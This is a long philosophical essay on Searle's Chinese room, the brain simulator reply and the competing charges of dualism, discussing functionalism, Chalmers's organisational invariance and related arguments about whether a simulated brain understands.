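# Whether a simulated brain understands: the charge of dualism and the comparison with human neurons

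## What is the case of the simulated brain, and what is in dispute about it?

The simulated brain is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A computer runs a program that reproduces each firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story in Chinese and answers questions about it. The computer's answers match hers. Philosophers dispute whether the computer understands what the Chinese words mean, as she does, or only produces the right replies.

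The case comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at Berkeley, had heard it from AI researchers as an objection to his views, and he answered that the computer would understand nothing. In the paper, he argues against a thesis he calls strong AI, which holds that running the right program is enough by itself for having a mind. He accepts the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He takes it as an empirical fact that brain processes produce intentionality, the feature of mental states that makes them about something, as a belief can be about rain. He uses the story of the Chinese room to try to prove that running a program never produces intentionality by itself.

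### The Chinese room

In Searle's thought experiment, a clerk who reads English but not Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by shape alone and for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and some questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he returns his answers. Searle based the set-up on programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. In time the rules become so good, and the clerk so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program does not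 understand Chinese either, since it has nothing that the clerk lacks.

*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs Searle's argument with two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. It follows that strong AI is false. The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole room understands Chinese although the person inside does not. Other critics accept Searle's claim about the room as he describes it but object to the program, which they say is nothing like what goes on in a speaker's head. They ask what happens if the program instead simulates the speaker's brain.

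### The brain simulator reply

As Searle reports this objection, the new program simulates the actual sequence of firings at the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, in a Chinese speaker who is understanding stories and answering questions about them. It contains no stored information about restaurants. It may even consist of many programs running in parallel, which is presumably how the brain works. His critics say that such a machine surely understands the stories. If we refuse to say so, they ask, "wouldn't we also have to deny that native Chinese speakers understood the stories?" They also ask what could differ, at the level of the synapses, between the computer's program and the brain's.

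Those closing questions contain an argument of their own, the parity argument. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The speaker's brain and the computer go through the same pattern of firings.
2. Any fault in that pattern that kept the computer from understanding would keep the speaker from understanding too.
3. The speaker understands.
4. So the pattern has no such fault, and nobody can use one to deny understanding to the computer.

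The argument is valid, but how much it shows depends on whether the pattern of firings is all that matters for understanding. Someone who denies that a simulated brain understands can accept every step and say that the real brain has something besides the pattern, as Searle does.

Before doing so, he remarks that the reply is odd for a believer in strong AI. As he understood it, strong AI was attractive because it held that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, so one could study the mind and ignore neurophysiology. If we had to know how the brain works to do AI, he says, we would not bother with AI. This is a fair criticism of a research programme, but it does not answer the objection, because strong AI requires that some program be enough for a mind, and a program that simulates neurons is still a program.

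Nobody has yet built such a machine for any brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), models of worms and fruit flies reproduce some behaviours and circuit activity, but comprehensive work on mice and humans remains at the proof-of-concept stage. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that researchers at Jülich in Germany have since shown that a supercomputer can run a network as large as the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons. In the same article, the physicist Thomas Nowotny cautions that matching the brain's size does not make a network a simulation of the brain.

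Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "simulation" for models that match a system's outputs by any means, such as a language model trained on somebody's diary. They call a model an "emulation" if it produces the outputs by going through the same internal steps as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. Philosophers call Searle's machine a simulation, but in this sense it is an emulation, because it copies the speaker's internal steps as well as the outward behaviour.

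### The water pipes

Searle answers by imagining that the clerk operates a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the clerk looks up in an English program which valves to turn on and off. After he has made all the right "firings", the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle argues that neither the clerk nor the pipes understand Chinese. He also rejects the suggestion that the two together understand it, because the clerk could in principle memorise the layout and carry out every firing in his imagination, and still not understand Chinese.

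Searle objects that the brain simulator copies only the form of the neuron firings, their order and pattern, which valves can produce as well as neurons can. It leaves out what he calls the causal powers of the brain, meaning whatever in the brain produces understanding. A computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

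Searle denies only that something can understand solely because it runs a program. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with neurons, axons and dendrites, would think too. He also allows that Martians might have minds although their brains are made of different stuff. He treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could run on a chemistry without chlorophyll.

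The water-pipe example supports Searle's conclusion less strongly than the Chinese room does. In the room, Searle could appeal to what he himself would and would not know after following the rules. With the pipes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the man merely helps the system along, and the verdict no longer rests on his ignorance. It rests instead on the intuition that waterworks do not understand. Most people share that intuition, but someone who thinks the right organisation is enough for understanding will answer that this waterworks does understand, strange as that sounds, and the example gives her no independent reason to change her mind. The version in which the man memorises the pipes restores the appeal to first-person knowledge, but it also reopens the systems reply, because his ignorance counts against the machine only if nothing in him could understand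 Chinese without his knowing it.

### Understanding and consciousness

Whether the simulated brain understands Chinese is a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be it. Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding and intentionality, and mentions consciousness only in passing. Its definition of intentionality also distinguishes intentionality from consciousness, because it excludes undirected anxiety, which is an experience but is not about anything.

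Searle later tied understanding to consciousness. His link depends on a distinction between original intentionality, the aboutness that a state has in itself, and derived intentionality, which ink marks have only because somebody interprets them. He grants computers only the derived kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to hold that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. In 2010 he described the Chinese room as showing that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The original argument does not directly support this wider conclusion. A critic might hold that a program could create understanding without any consciousness, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language.

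So anyone who argues that the simulated brain does not understand because it has no experiences needs the further premise that understanding requires experience. Those who reject that premise can accept that the machine feels nothing and still hold that it knows what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

### What the positions on mind and body imply for the case

Substance dualists hold that minds are non-physical things distinct from bodies. René Descartes, the most famous of them, thought there were two kinds of substance: matter, which is extended in space, and mind, which thinks. On this view, copying all of a speaker's neuron firings copies only the bodily side of the speaker, and the computer understands only if it also has a non-physical mind. Descartes did not expect this difficulty to arise, because he thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever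 anyone said in its presence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes the passage.

Property dualists hold that there is only physical stuff, but that some of it has mental properties "distinct from and irreducible to" the physical, in the wording of the *Encyclopedia of Neuroscience* entry *Dualism (Property Dualism, Substance dualism)*. On this view, the simulated brain has such properties if they accompany a certain pattern of activity, but not if they accompany only living neural tissue.

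Physicalists hold that everything, including minds, is physical or determined by what is physical. Physicalism does not decide the case either, because the speaker's brain and the computer are both physical objects that differ physically in many ways, and a physicalist still has to say which physical facts determine understanding. Two well-known theories of what a mental state is give opposite answers.

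Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. Pain, for example, might be whatever state bodily damage typically causes and the creature tries to avoid. The same state can then occur in systems made of different materials, which philosophers call multiple realisability. On this view, if the simulated brain has states with the same causes and effects as the speaker's, it understands Chinese, and so do the water pipes. Functionalists disagree about which causes and effects count. Some require a match at the detailed level of neural networks, and others require the right connections with the outside world, which a computer given only text may lack. Most functionalists are physicalists, though their definition does not require that whatever has these causes and effects be physical.

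Identity theorists hold that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. In the standard example, pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. If understanding Chinese is a kind of neural state, a computer made of transistors cannot be in that state, because it has no neurons. An identity theorist can therefore deny that the simulated brain understands without appealing to anything non-physical. She would also have to deny that the Martians understand, whereas Searle does not. His own view, biological naturalism, is that brain processes cause mental states and that these states are higher-level features of the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as an attempt to combine dualism with identity theory, or to waffle between them.

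### Three claims that people run together

Searle claims that believers in machine minds are dualists. He writes that strong AI has no chance "unless you accept some form of dualism", because it treats the mind as something that could exist apart from any particular brain.

Searle's opponents return the charge of dualism, applying it to those who deny that machines understand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of the first critics to reply in 1980, objected to Searle's insistence on the first-person point of view. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, argued that Searle's doctrine hardly differs from a property dualism in which mental properties have no effects of their own, except that his later works add an irreducible self. Searle rejects the dualist label.

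According to the parity argument, the denial that a simulated brain understands would, if sound, also apply to human brains. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this argument in 2002. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he argued that a brain succeeds by manipulating neurotransmitter concentrations and other mechanisms that are meaningless in themselves.

Each charge of dualism is about what the other side must believe. Proving either charge would not show whether the simulated brain understands, since dualism might be true, and both charges could be correct. The dispute is partly about what "dualism" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as dualistic any hypothesis on which thought requires the right conscious experiences. By that standard, a physicalist who thinks understanding must be conscious counts as a dualist, though she does not by the definitions of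 substance and property dualism. The parity argument does not depend on any view about dualism. It tests whether Searle's reasoning proves too much.

Parity can still lead to dualism, as it did for Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716). He imagined a thinking machine enlarged until one could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, he said, one would find only parts working on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine. A brain enlarged in the same way would also show only parts at work. If someone denies that the simulated brain understands, for a reason that applies equally to neurons, but still believes that Chinese speakers understand, they have to look for the understanding outside the workings of the brain. To avoid dualism, Searle needs a reason that applies to the computer but not to neurons, and for this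 he appeals to the brain's causal powers.

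## Is it dualism to think that a program could understand?

Searle brings the charge of dualism at the end of his 1980 paper, after concluding that no program is enough for a mind. He gives three explanations for why so many people have thought otherwise: they confuse two senses of "information processing", they still think like behaviourists and take the right answers as proof of a mind, and they are dualists without noticing it, even though AI writers often attack dualism in print. The charge is meant to explain why his opponents believe what they do, and the Chinese room argument does not depend on it.

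### The charge, step by step

Searle reasons as follows:

1. The definition of a program leaves open what runs it. The same program could run on an electronic machine, "a Cartesian mental substance, or a Hegelian world spirit".
2. Strong AI holds that to have a mind is to run the right program.
3. So, if strong AI is true, what makes something a mind has no intrinsic connection with the physical and chemical properties of brains. Brains just happen to be among the many things that can run the program.
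4. To separate the mind from the brain like this, "both conceptually and empirically", is dualism.
5. So strong AI is a form of dualism.

Searle concedes that strong AI is not dualist in Descartes's traditional sense, because it does not posit a mental substance alongside matter. He calls it Cartesian only because it separates what is mental about the mind from the actual properties of the brain. He makes the same charge against functionalism.

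Grover Maxwell, a philosopher of science at the University of Minnesota, sided with Searle in one of the commentaries printed with the paper and made the charge of dualism more exact. He wrote that functionalism is a "form-content dualism", in which form is everything and content does not matter, rather than a dualism of mind and body. He also classed functionalism as a variety of eliminative materialism, the view that there are no genuinely mental states. That view rules out a mental realm distinct from the physical one. Maxwell's objection is therefore that functionalists leave the mind out, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually mean by calling someone a dualist.

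### Independence from the brain and independence from matter

The definition of a program doesn't specify what must run it, but not every physical system can. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) argues that a physical system runs a program only if its parts have states that correspond to the program's states and would change as the program prescribes for every possible input, including inputs that never arrive. Few physical systems meet these conditions for any given complex program.

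Searle's second step is ambiguous. In a 1982 exchange of letters with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he says strong AI includes the thesis that the mind is just a computer program. A program is abstract, like a recipe, and by itself it causes nothing. If minds were literally programs, they would be abstract too, and the charge of dualism would have some force. But strong AI as defined so far requires only that *running* the right program be enough for a mind, and running a program is a physical process that uses electricity and gives off heat.

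The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a parody by Chalmers that relies on this difference. In the parody, recipes are only syntax, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle could answer that a recipe names its ingredients, and that following the same steps with plaster would not produce a cake. The parody shows that a program has powers when running that it lacks otherwise, but not that the material makes no difference.

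Sorting gives functionalists the better comparison they need. A simple way to put a row of numbered cards in order is to go along the row, comparing each card with the next and swapping them if the larger comes first, and to repeat this until a whole pass needs no swaps. If the row is 3, 1, 2, the first pass swaps 3 and 1 to give 1, 3, 2, then swaps 3 and 2 to give 1, 2, 3. The second pass needs no swaps, so the sorting is finished. A clerk can do this with cards, a computer with voltages, and a shunting engine with numbered railway wagons. The procedure isn't defined in terms of any of these materials, yet every time something is sorted, the sorting consists entirely of physical events.

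Sorting doesn't require any particular material, but it doesn't follow that sorting can happen without any material at all. Similarly, a club might survive losing any one member, but it could not survive losing all of them. Searle's third step is true if it means that a mind could exist without a brain, but it does not follow if it means that a mind could exist without matter.

Even the connection with the brain is closer than Searle suggests. If functionalists are right, the brain runs the program in a human being. Each of a Chinese speaker's thoughts is then an event in her brain, and a brain injury can destroy her Chinese. Chalmers says that neural properties matter in explaining thought because they determine how the parts affect one another. A functionalist may even expect never to find a mind without a brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett thought in 1987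 that programming was exactly what could give something a mind, but that it was "empirically unlikely" that the right programs could run on anything except organic human brains. He separates mind and brain conceptually but not empirically, and Searle's charge of dualism requires both separations.

The charge of dualism also fits some views better than others. Someone who thinks Schank's restaurant program understands can perhaps ignore the brain. But someone who thinks the brain simulator understands ignores only what the neurons are made of, since the programmers have to find out how every neuron in the speaker's brain affects the others before they can write the program.

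The view that a program could understand is not substance dualism, as Searle agrees, and it is not property dualism either. Once a pendulum, some gears and a dial are in place and working, there is a clock, and nobody has to add a further clock-property. Functionalists who are physicalists likewise say that once the parts are in place and have the right effects on one another, nothing more has to be added for there to be understanding. This is why *Functionalism and the argument from conceivability* (1985) could describe functionalism as the most appealing candidate for a materialistic theory of mind.

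Functionalists do give up one doctrine, identity theory. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), calls this doctrine "physicalism" and says that it is probably false if functionalism is true, because very different devices can realise the same abstract machine. If everyone who rejects identity theory is a dualist, then functionalists are dualists, but so is Searle, because he allows that Martians might have minds although their brains contain different stuff.

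Searle would answer that the Martians' brains need the right causal powers, whereas a program needs only something to run on. As an example, he cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle and the functionalists disagree about which physical facts matter to the mind, but neither side has to believe in anything non-physical.

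### Could something immaterial run the program?

Searle's remark about a mental substance and a world spirit does point to something functionalists accept. Their definition does not require that whatever plays the roles be physical, so functionalism is officially neutral between materialism and dualism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. In *Functionalism and Materialism*, McGinn notes that functionalists usually assume that some material or other underlies the function, and asks whether it is clear that an immaterial substance could not do so.

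According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Contingent Materialism", a 1984 article by David Cole and Robert Foelber, describes a mind that changes from a material to an immaterial form neuron by neuron. Suppose that each immaterial replacement responds to its neighbours and acts on them just as the lost neuron did. A functionalist then has to say that a Chinese speaker who goes through the change still understands Chinese at the end, when she has no brain.

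Functionalism does not imply physicalism, but that does not make it a form of dualism, because it allows for spirits without claiming that any exist. Similarly, a definition of "clock" might allow for an angel who keeps perfect time, and a watchmaker can accept that definition without believing in angels. Bailey makes a related point about persons in *You could be immaterial (or not)*, arguing that materialists do better to say that we are wholly material without adding that we must be.

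The concession is a problem for a physicalist who thinks that minds could not possibly have been immaterial. She has to add to functionalism the condition that something physical plays the role, and the functional definition gives her no reason to add it. Searle's remark is an objection to her view, but not to that of the more common kind of physicalist, who claims only that in our world everything that plays the role is physical.

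### Storms, fires and milk

Searle supports the charge with another argument, which does not depend on how we define dualism. Nobody thinks that a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn the neighbourhood down, or that we could produce milk and sugar by simulating lactation and photosynthesis. He says that understanding is also a biological phenomenon, and as likely as lactation and photosynthesis to depend on its specific biochemistry. He thinks people expect a simulation of understanding to understand only because they already believe the mind is independent of "quite specific material causes". If they have some other reason to treat understanding differently from milk, this argument gives him no reason to call them dualists.

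Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a brain. In a later paper, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says it can do this in the same sense that it can simulate the weather, the New York stock market or the pattern of airline flights over Latin America. A computer can simulate anything that we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, so its ability to simulate the brain is no evidence that the brain is anything like a computer.

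In *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the psychologist Stevan Harnad makes the same point with a furnace. A simulated furnace can heat a simulated house but not a real one. Harnad thinks we can imagine that the mind is different only because thinking, unlike heating, is invisible to everyone but the thinker. He is right that no instrument can settle whether a simulation thinks, but this also weakens his analogy. We know that the simulated furnace doesn't heat the real house because we can check, and we have no such way to check that a simulated speaker lacks understanding.

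Searle uses the storm to accuse his opponents of detaching the mind from matter, but *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) uses it to object to explaining consciousness in physical terms at all. The paper describes a flawless simulation of a storm, whose code never gets wet, and concludes that "a simulated subject is not a subject". It then compares physicalist explanations of consciousness to the simulation, since they describe how the brain works but don't explain why pain hurts. This objection to physicalism is weak, because a meteorologist's explanation of rain is not wet either, and nobody concludes from this that rain is more than physical.

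Every version of the comparison relies on an inference from other simulations to this one, which is not valid as it stands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland agrees with Searle that we cannot infer that a simulation has a given property just because the original has it. But by the same rule, if a system that simulates a brain does not understand Chinese, we cannot infer that the brain does not. Copeland thinks that Searle makes this mistake when he extends the Chinese room from traditional AI programs to computational theories of the brain. Whether a simulation shares a property with the original depends on the property, so we have to ask what sort of property understanding is.

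### Properties that depend on organisation

Unlike a storm, a calculation actually takes place when a computer simulates it. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator and someone enters 7 + 5, the computer shows 12 and has really done the sum, as the calculator would have. If it simulates a clerk sorting numbers, the numbers end up sorted.

Searle would dispute the example of the calculator. He says that a computer that prints "4" when asked for 2 plus 2 has no idea that "4" means 4, and that his desk adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality. If calculating means thinking about numbers, neither the real calculator nor the simulated one calculates. The comparison still holds, because the simulation does whatever the calculator did. In his 1982 letter, Dennett gives an example that avoids the issue of meaning. A computer that runs an oil refinery actually controls the refinery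 rather than simulating control of it. Dennett adds that Searle had admitted in conversation that a program could in principle duplicate, not just simulate, the brain's power to control a human body.

Chalmers calls the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another its causal topology. This pattern leaves out what the parts are made of and how they produce their effects. A property is organisational, or an "organisational invariant" in his terms, if a system keeps it through any change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, swapping a small part for another that does the same local job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

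Most properties fail this test. An aeroplane on the ground can keep the causal pattern it had in the air, but it no longer flies. If we replace the parts involved in digestion with pieces of metal that affect one another in the same way, no food gets broken down. A tube filled with peanut butter is no longer a tube of toothpaste, and a hurricane needs wind. According to Chalmers, a simulation only simulates properties of this kind, but it reproduces organisational ones. We should therefore expect that simulating a storm or milk won't produce the real thing, and we can't conclude anything about understanding from these examples until we know which kind of property understanding is.

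Put together with the brain simulator, the rule yields an argument:

1. A program can specify the pattern in which the parts of a Chinese speaker's brain affect one another.
2. A computer that runs the program in the right way has the same pattern.
3. Understanding is an organisational property, so that of two systems with the same pattern, either both understand or neither does.
4. The speaker understands.
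5. So the computer understands.

Chalmers makes an exception for states that depend partly on the surroundings. Knowing that it is raining, for example, requires rain. If knowing what a hamburger is requires some past contact with hamburgers, the program supplies only the part of that knowledge that depends on the brain.

Copying the pattern takes more than copying the answers, though Searle says that a simulation needs only "the right input and output and a program in the middle". Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, show the difference with a toy system. It has two parts, *x* and *y*, each of which is either 0 or 1. At each tick it takes an input *u*, also 0 or 1, and updates by the rules

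*x*(next) = *y*

*y*(next) = *x* ⊕ *u*

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and otherwise 0. The output is the value of *x*. Suppose both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1 and then 0. After the first tick, *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. After the second, *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. So the outputs are 0, 0, 1.

A table that lists the right output for every series of inputs also gives 0, 0, 1. But if someone sets *y* to 0 in the toy system after the first tick, the system's last output changes to 0. The table has no part that plays the role of *y*, so nobody can make the same change to it. A machine with two registers, wired to follow the rules, has such a part, whatever the registers are made of. The machine therefore has the toy system's organisation, while the table only matches its outputs.

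Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on organisation of this kind, then anything that really has the organisation has the consciousness, even if outsiders call it a simulation. They do not claim that every simulation qualifies, and their result leaves open whether consciousness does depend on organisation. But it means that a sceptic has to name something relevant that the brain has and the machine lacks, rather than just point out that the machine is a simulation. Searle names the brain's causal powers but does not say what they are.

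The dispute is therefore over the third premise of the argument above, and Chalmers's support for it will not convince everyone. For belief, learning and perception, he relies on functionalism, which Searle rejects. For conscious experience, which he does not think is physical, he relies on a thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one. He also remarks that wind is part of the concept of a hurricane, whereas there is no such obvious obstacle to treating cognition as a matter of organisation. That is true, but people had the concept of milk long before anyone knew its chemistry. Perhaps understanding likewise needs particular materials and we have yet to find this out.

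### Artificial hearts and limbs

Some things that bodies do are unlike both a simulated storm, which is not a real storm, and a simulated sum, which is a real sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an artificial heart is a simulation of a heart or a heart made from different materials, and whether people with artificial limbs walk or only simulate walking. Most of us would say that these people walk, and that robots with legs do too. So an activity that is normally biological need not depend on biological material.

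An artificial heart works because it physically moves the patient's blood, which plastic and metal can do as well as muscle. Its success does not make pumping blood an organisational property. A computer model of the heart can have valves and chambers that affect one another in just the right way, but a patient connected to it would die because the model moves no blood. Similarly, a steel apparatus could replace a mammary gland if it produced real milk, which a simulation of the gland would not do.

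If understanding is like pumping, we need to know what effect a brain must have in order to understand Chinese. A brain affects the rest of the body mostly by sending signals along nerves, and a suitably connected computer could send those too. The computer would then be an artificial brain in the way that the pump is an artificial heart. Searle would object that a speaker's understanding is more than the signals her brain sends out, since the Chinese room also gives the right answers without understanding Chinese. But then his comparison with milk supports him less than he wants. We can check whether the steel apparatus works by collecting the milk and testing it. Searle names no corresponding product of the brain except understanding itself, and whether the computer has that is the question we are trying to answer.

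### The dilemma about information processing

Searle himself discusses another reason that defenders of strong AI give for treating the mind differently from the weather. They say that minds and computers process information, while fires and rainstorms do not. In their view, a computer running the same program as the brain does the same information processing, and this processing is the essence of the mental.

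Searle answers that "information processing" can mean two things. If it involves intentionality, as when a person works on an arithmetic problem or answers questions about a story, then the computer does not process information. It only manipulates symbols that mean something to its programmers and users. If it involves no intentionality and just means taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, then the computer does process information, but so do typewriters, stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes, and it is up to outside observers to treat the inputs and outputs as information. On either meaning, he argues, the computer has no special similarity to the mind.

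Searle's dilemma is a good reply to anyone who thinks that processing information is enough for a mind, but it is weaker against the argument from organisation. If we take "information processing" in the richer sense, his claim that computers do none of it is the conclusion of the Chinese room argument, so the dilemma cannot support that argument. If we take it in the thinner sense, a functionalist can agree that stomachs process information without concluding that they have minds. She claims only that a particular organisation is enough for a mind, and stomachs lack that organisation.

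Chalmers replies that digestion carries out some computation, as any physical process does, but that this is not what makes it digestion, because his desktop computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything. He claims that cognition is different, because the computation a system carries out is what makes it think. One may doubt this claim, but the fact that stomachs compute is not evidence against it.

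Searle later extended his point about outside observers, arguing that a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the right structure. Block, Chalmers and others answered that a computer differs from the wall in what it would do if its inputs or states were different. That difference does not depend on anyone's interpretation. In the water-pipe brain, an observer may choose to call an open valve "1" or "0", but that choice does not affect whether opening it sends water to the next valve.

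This answer establishes that the machine has an organisation of its own, but not that this organisation means anything. Philosophers have since worked on whether meaning can come from causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two families of answers. Some hold that an inner state means *kiwi* because of its links with other inner states, such as those for *bird* and *flightless*. Others hold that it means *kiwi* because it has the right causal connection with kiwis in the outside world. Searle accepts neither account, but if either is right, a system's states can have meaning that no observer assigned, and "information processing" has more senses than his two.

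### The beer-can machine

In his 1982 reply to Dennett, Searle imagines a system built out of beer cans, with the right program and the right inputs and outputs. He says that on his opponents' view this system *must* have mental states, not merely simulate them or possibly have them. It would have to feel thirsty, worry about itemised tax deductions and think that Proust is a better writer than Balzac. Searle regards this as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, and says that Dennett has accepted the conclusion.

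Thirst is a favourable example for Searle because it involves more than the brain. Lack of water in the body normally causes it, drinking relieves it, and it feels unpleasant. Beer cans that exchange signals with a keyboard do not need water, so a functionalist who includes the body in her definition of thirst can deny that they are thirsty.

She has to say more about Dennett's case, in which the cans, suitably speeded up, take control of a living human body. Then the body really dries out, its signals reach the cans, and the cans make the body look for a drink. Everything in the causal role of thirst is present, and none of it is simulated. The feeling may still be missing. Whether feelings are a matter of organisation is a question about consciousness that we cannot answer from the causal role alone.

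Having an opinion about Proust is closer to understanding Chinese, since it does not depend on a bodily need or, as far as anyone can tell, on a particular feeling. If the cans copied the organisation of a reader's brain, the functionalist would have to accept that they could have such an opinion, which Searle finds absurd. This would take billions of cans, each responding to its neighbours as a neuron does. It is hard to judge how absurd this is, because nobody has any experience of such a system and people tend to picture a heap of cans instead.

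If Searle is right that it is absurd to think a system of beer cans could have a mind, the functionalist's mistake is to ascribe a mind to the wrong physical object. The example may therefore be evidence against functionalism as a theory of which physical things have minds, but it doesn't support the charge of dualism.

Searle defends his verdict on the cans by comparing a steam locomotive with an electric one. Both can pull the same train at the same speed, although they work on different internal principles, and in the same way two systems can behave alike although only one of them has a mind. This is a fair objection to judging minds by behaviour alone. But a can machine that simulates a brain copies the brain's internal steps as well as its behaviour, so the comparison fits it less well than he suggests. Both locomotives also really pull the train, so whether the cans think about Proust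 depends on whether thinking is like pulling a train or like raising steam, which only the steam locomotive can do.

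## Does Searle's own argument depend on dualism?

Searle's opponents think that he is the dualist. The accusation goes back to the commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed with his paper in 1980. Douglas Hofstadter took Searle to believe in the soul, and Searle complained that Hofstadter had misrepresented him at almost every point.

Critics call Searle a dualist for different reasons. Some argue that if a perfect simulation of a brain doesn't understand, the brain must have something non-physical. Others object to how much he relies on what the clerk can tell about his own mind, or compare the brain's causal powers to a soul. A further charge concerns biological naturalism, his general theory of the mind, which he mostly developed after 1980.

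### What the simulation lacks

The simplest version of the charge runs like this:

1. The computer matches the speaker's brain in every physical respect that matters for understanding.
2. The speaker understands Chinese and the computer does not.
3. So something non-physical makes the difference.

The argument is valid, but Searle rejects the first premise. The computer matches the brain in the pattern of its firings but differs in nearly everything else. A neuron fires when charged atoms of sodium and potassium cross its membrane, and it usually passes the signal on by releasing chemicals. Water running through a valve involves neither process. Someone who thinks such differences matter may be wrong, but the differences are physical.

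A critic could repair the charge of dualism by showing that understanding depends only on a system's pattern of activity and not on its material, as functionalists claim. But then Searle would only be wrong about which physical facts produce understanding, and that mistake would not make him a dualist.

Another repair is to change the example. Suppose we build a molecule-for-molecule copy of the Chinese speaker instead of programming a computer. Someone who denies that the copy understands Chinese can't point to a physical difference between the two bodies. She could appeal to the copy's history, since it has never seen a hamburger or had a Chinese teacher, but without some such reason she would have to appeal to something non-physical. Searle does not deny that the copy understands Chinese. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), as Sepetyi quotes him, he holds that "type-identical neurobiological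 causes would have type-identical mentalistic effects". So, on his view, the copy has whatever mental states the speaker's brain produces.

The word "zombie" has caused some confusion here. Philosophers usually use it for a being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no consciousness, and many who think such beings are possible conclude that physicalism is false. Searle has used it for a robot that behaves as we do but has no mind. His robot differs from us physically, so a physicalist can accept that it might exist.

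The critic may still object that Searle has never identified the physical difference that matters. This is true, and the missing evidence weakens his case, but it doesn't show that he believes in anything non-physical.

### What the clerk can tell about himself

Searle's argument about the Chinese room starts from the clerk, who finds no understanding of Chinese in himself. Dennett (1980), in *The milk of human intentionality*, suspected that Searle was trying to capture the inner point of view of a conscious agent, and thought the attempt misconceived. He also asked whether Searle wouldn't understand Chinese if the program controlled a robot and the robot were Searle's own body.

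Searle replied that Dennett had not told us what was going on in the agent's mind. If the program has him pass the salt whenever somebody holds up a certain sign, he will soon guess what the sign means and so begin to learn Chinese. If the program contains no such clues, he will learn nothing, even though the body is his. Searle wrote that we should "always insist on the first person point of view" in these discussions.

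Larry Hauser, the philosopher who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the Chinese room, thinks that this is where Searle follows Descartes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his 2002 paper, Hauser objects that Searle moves from its seeming obvious to him that he understands nothing to his really understanding nothing. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but it may not always be so. Written out, the reasoning that Hauser attacks is this:

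1. The clerk is not aware of understanding any Chinese.
2. Anyone who understands a language is aware of understanding it.
3. So the clerk does not understand Chinese.

The second premise is close to Descartes's doctrine that we are aware of every thought while we have it. This is doubtful as a general doctrine. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point to objects there far more accurately than chance. This condition, called blindsight, suggests that people can take in visual information without being aware of doing so, and perhaps something similar could happen with language.

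But Searle claimed something weaker than the second premise. In his 1980 response to the commentators, he allowed that we might discover that, contrary to his deepest beliefs, he was a competent speaker of Mandarin, but we would have to establish that he unconsciously knew the meanings of a large number of Chinese expressions. Two other commentators, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, accused him of assuming that no second mind could be based on his mental processes without his knowing. He answered that, for all he knew, this assumption might be false. He assumed only that nobody can understand Chinese without knowing the meaning of any Chinese words.

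That is a much better premise, and we can apply it to the clerk without relying on his introspection. We can ask him in English what the symbol for "hamburger" means, or ask him to point to the hamburger on a Chinese menu. He will fail, and anyone can observe it. So we don't need a Cartesian assumption to conclude that the clerk, as an English speaker, knows no Chinese.

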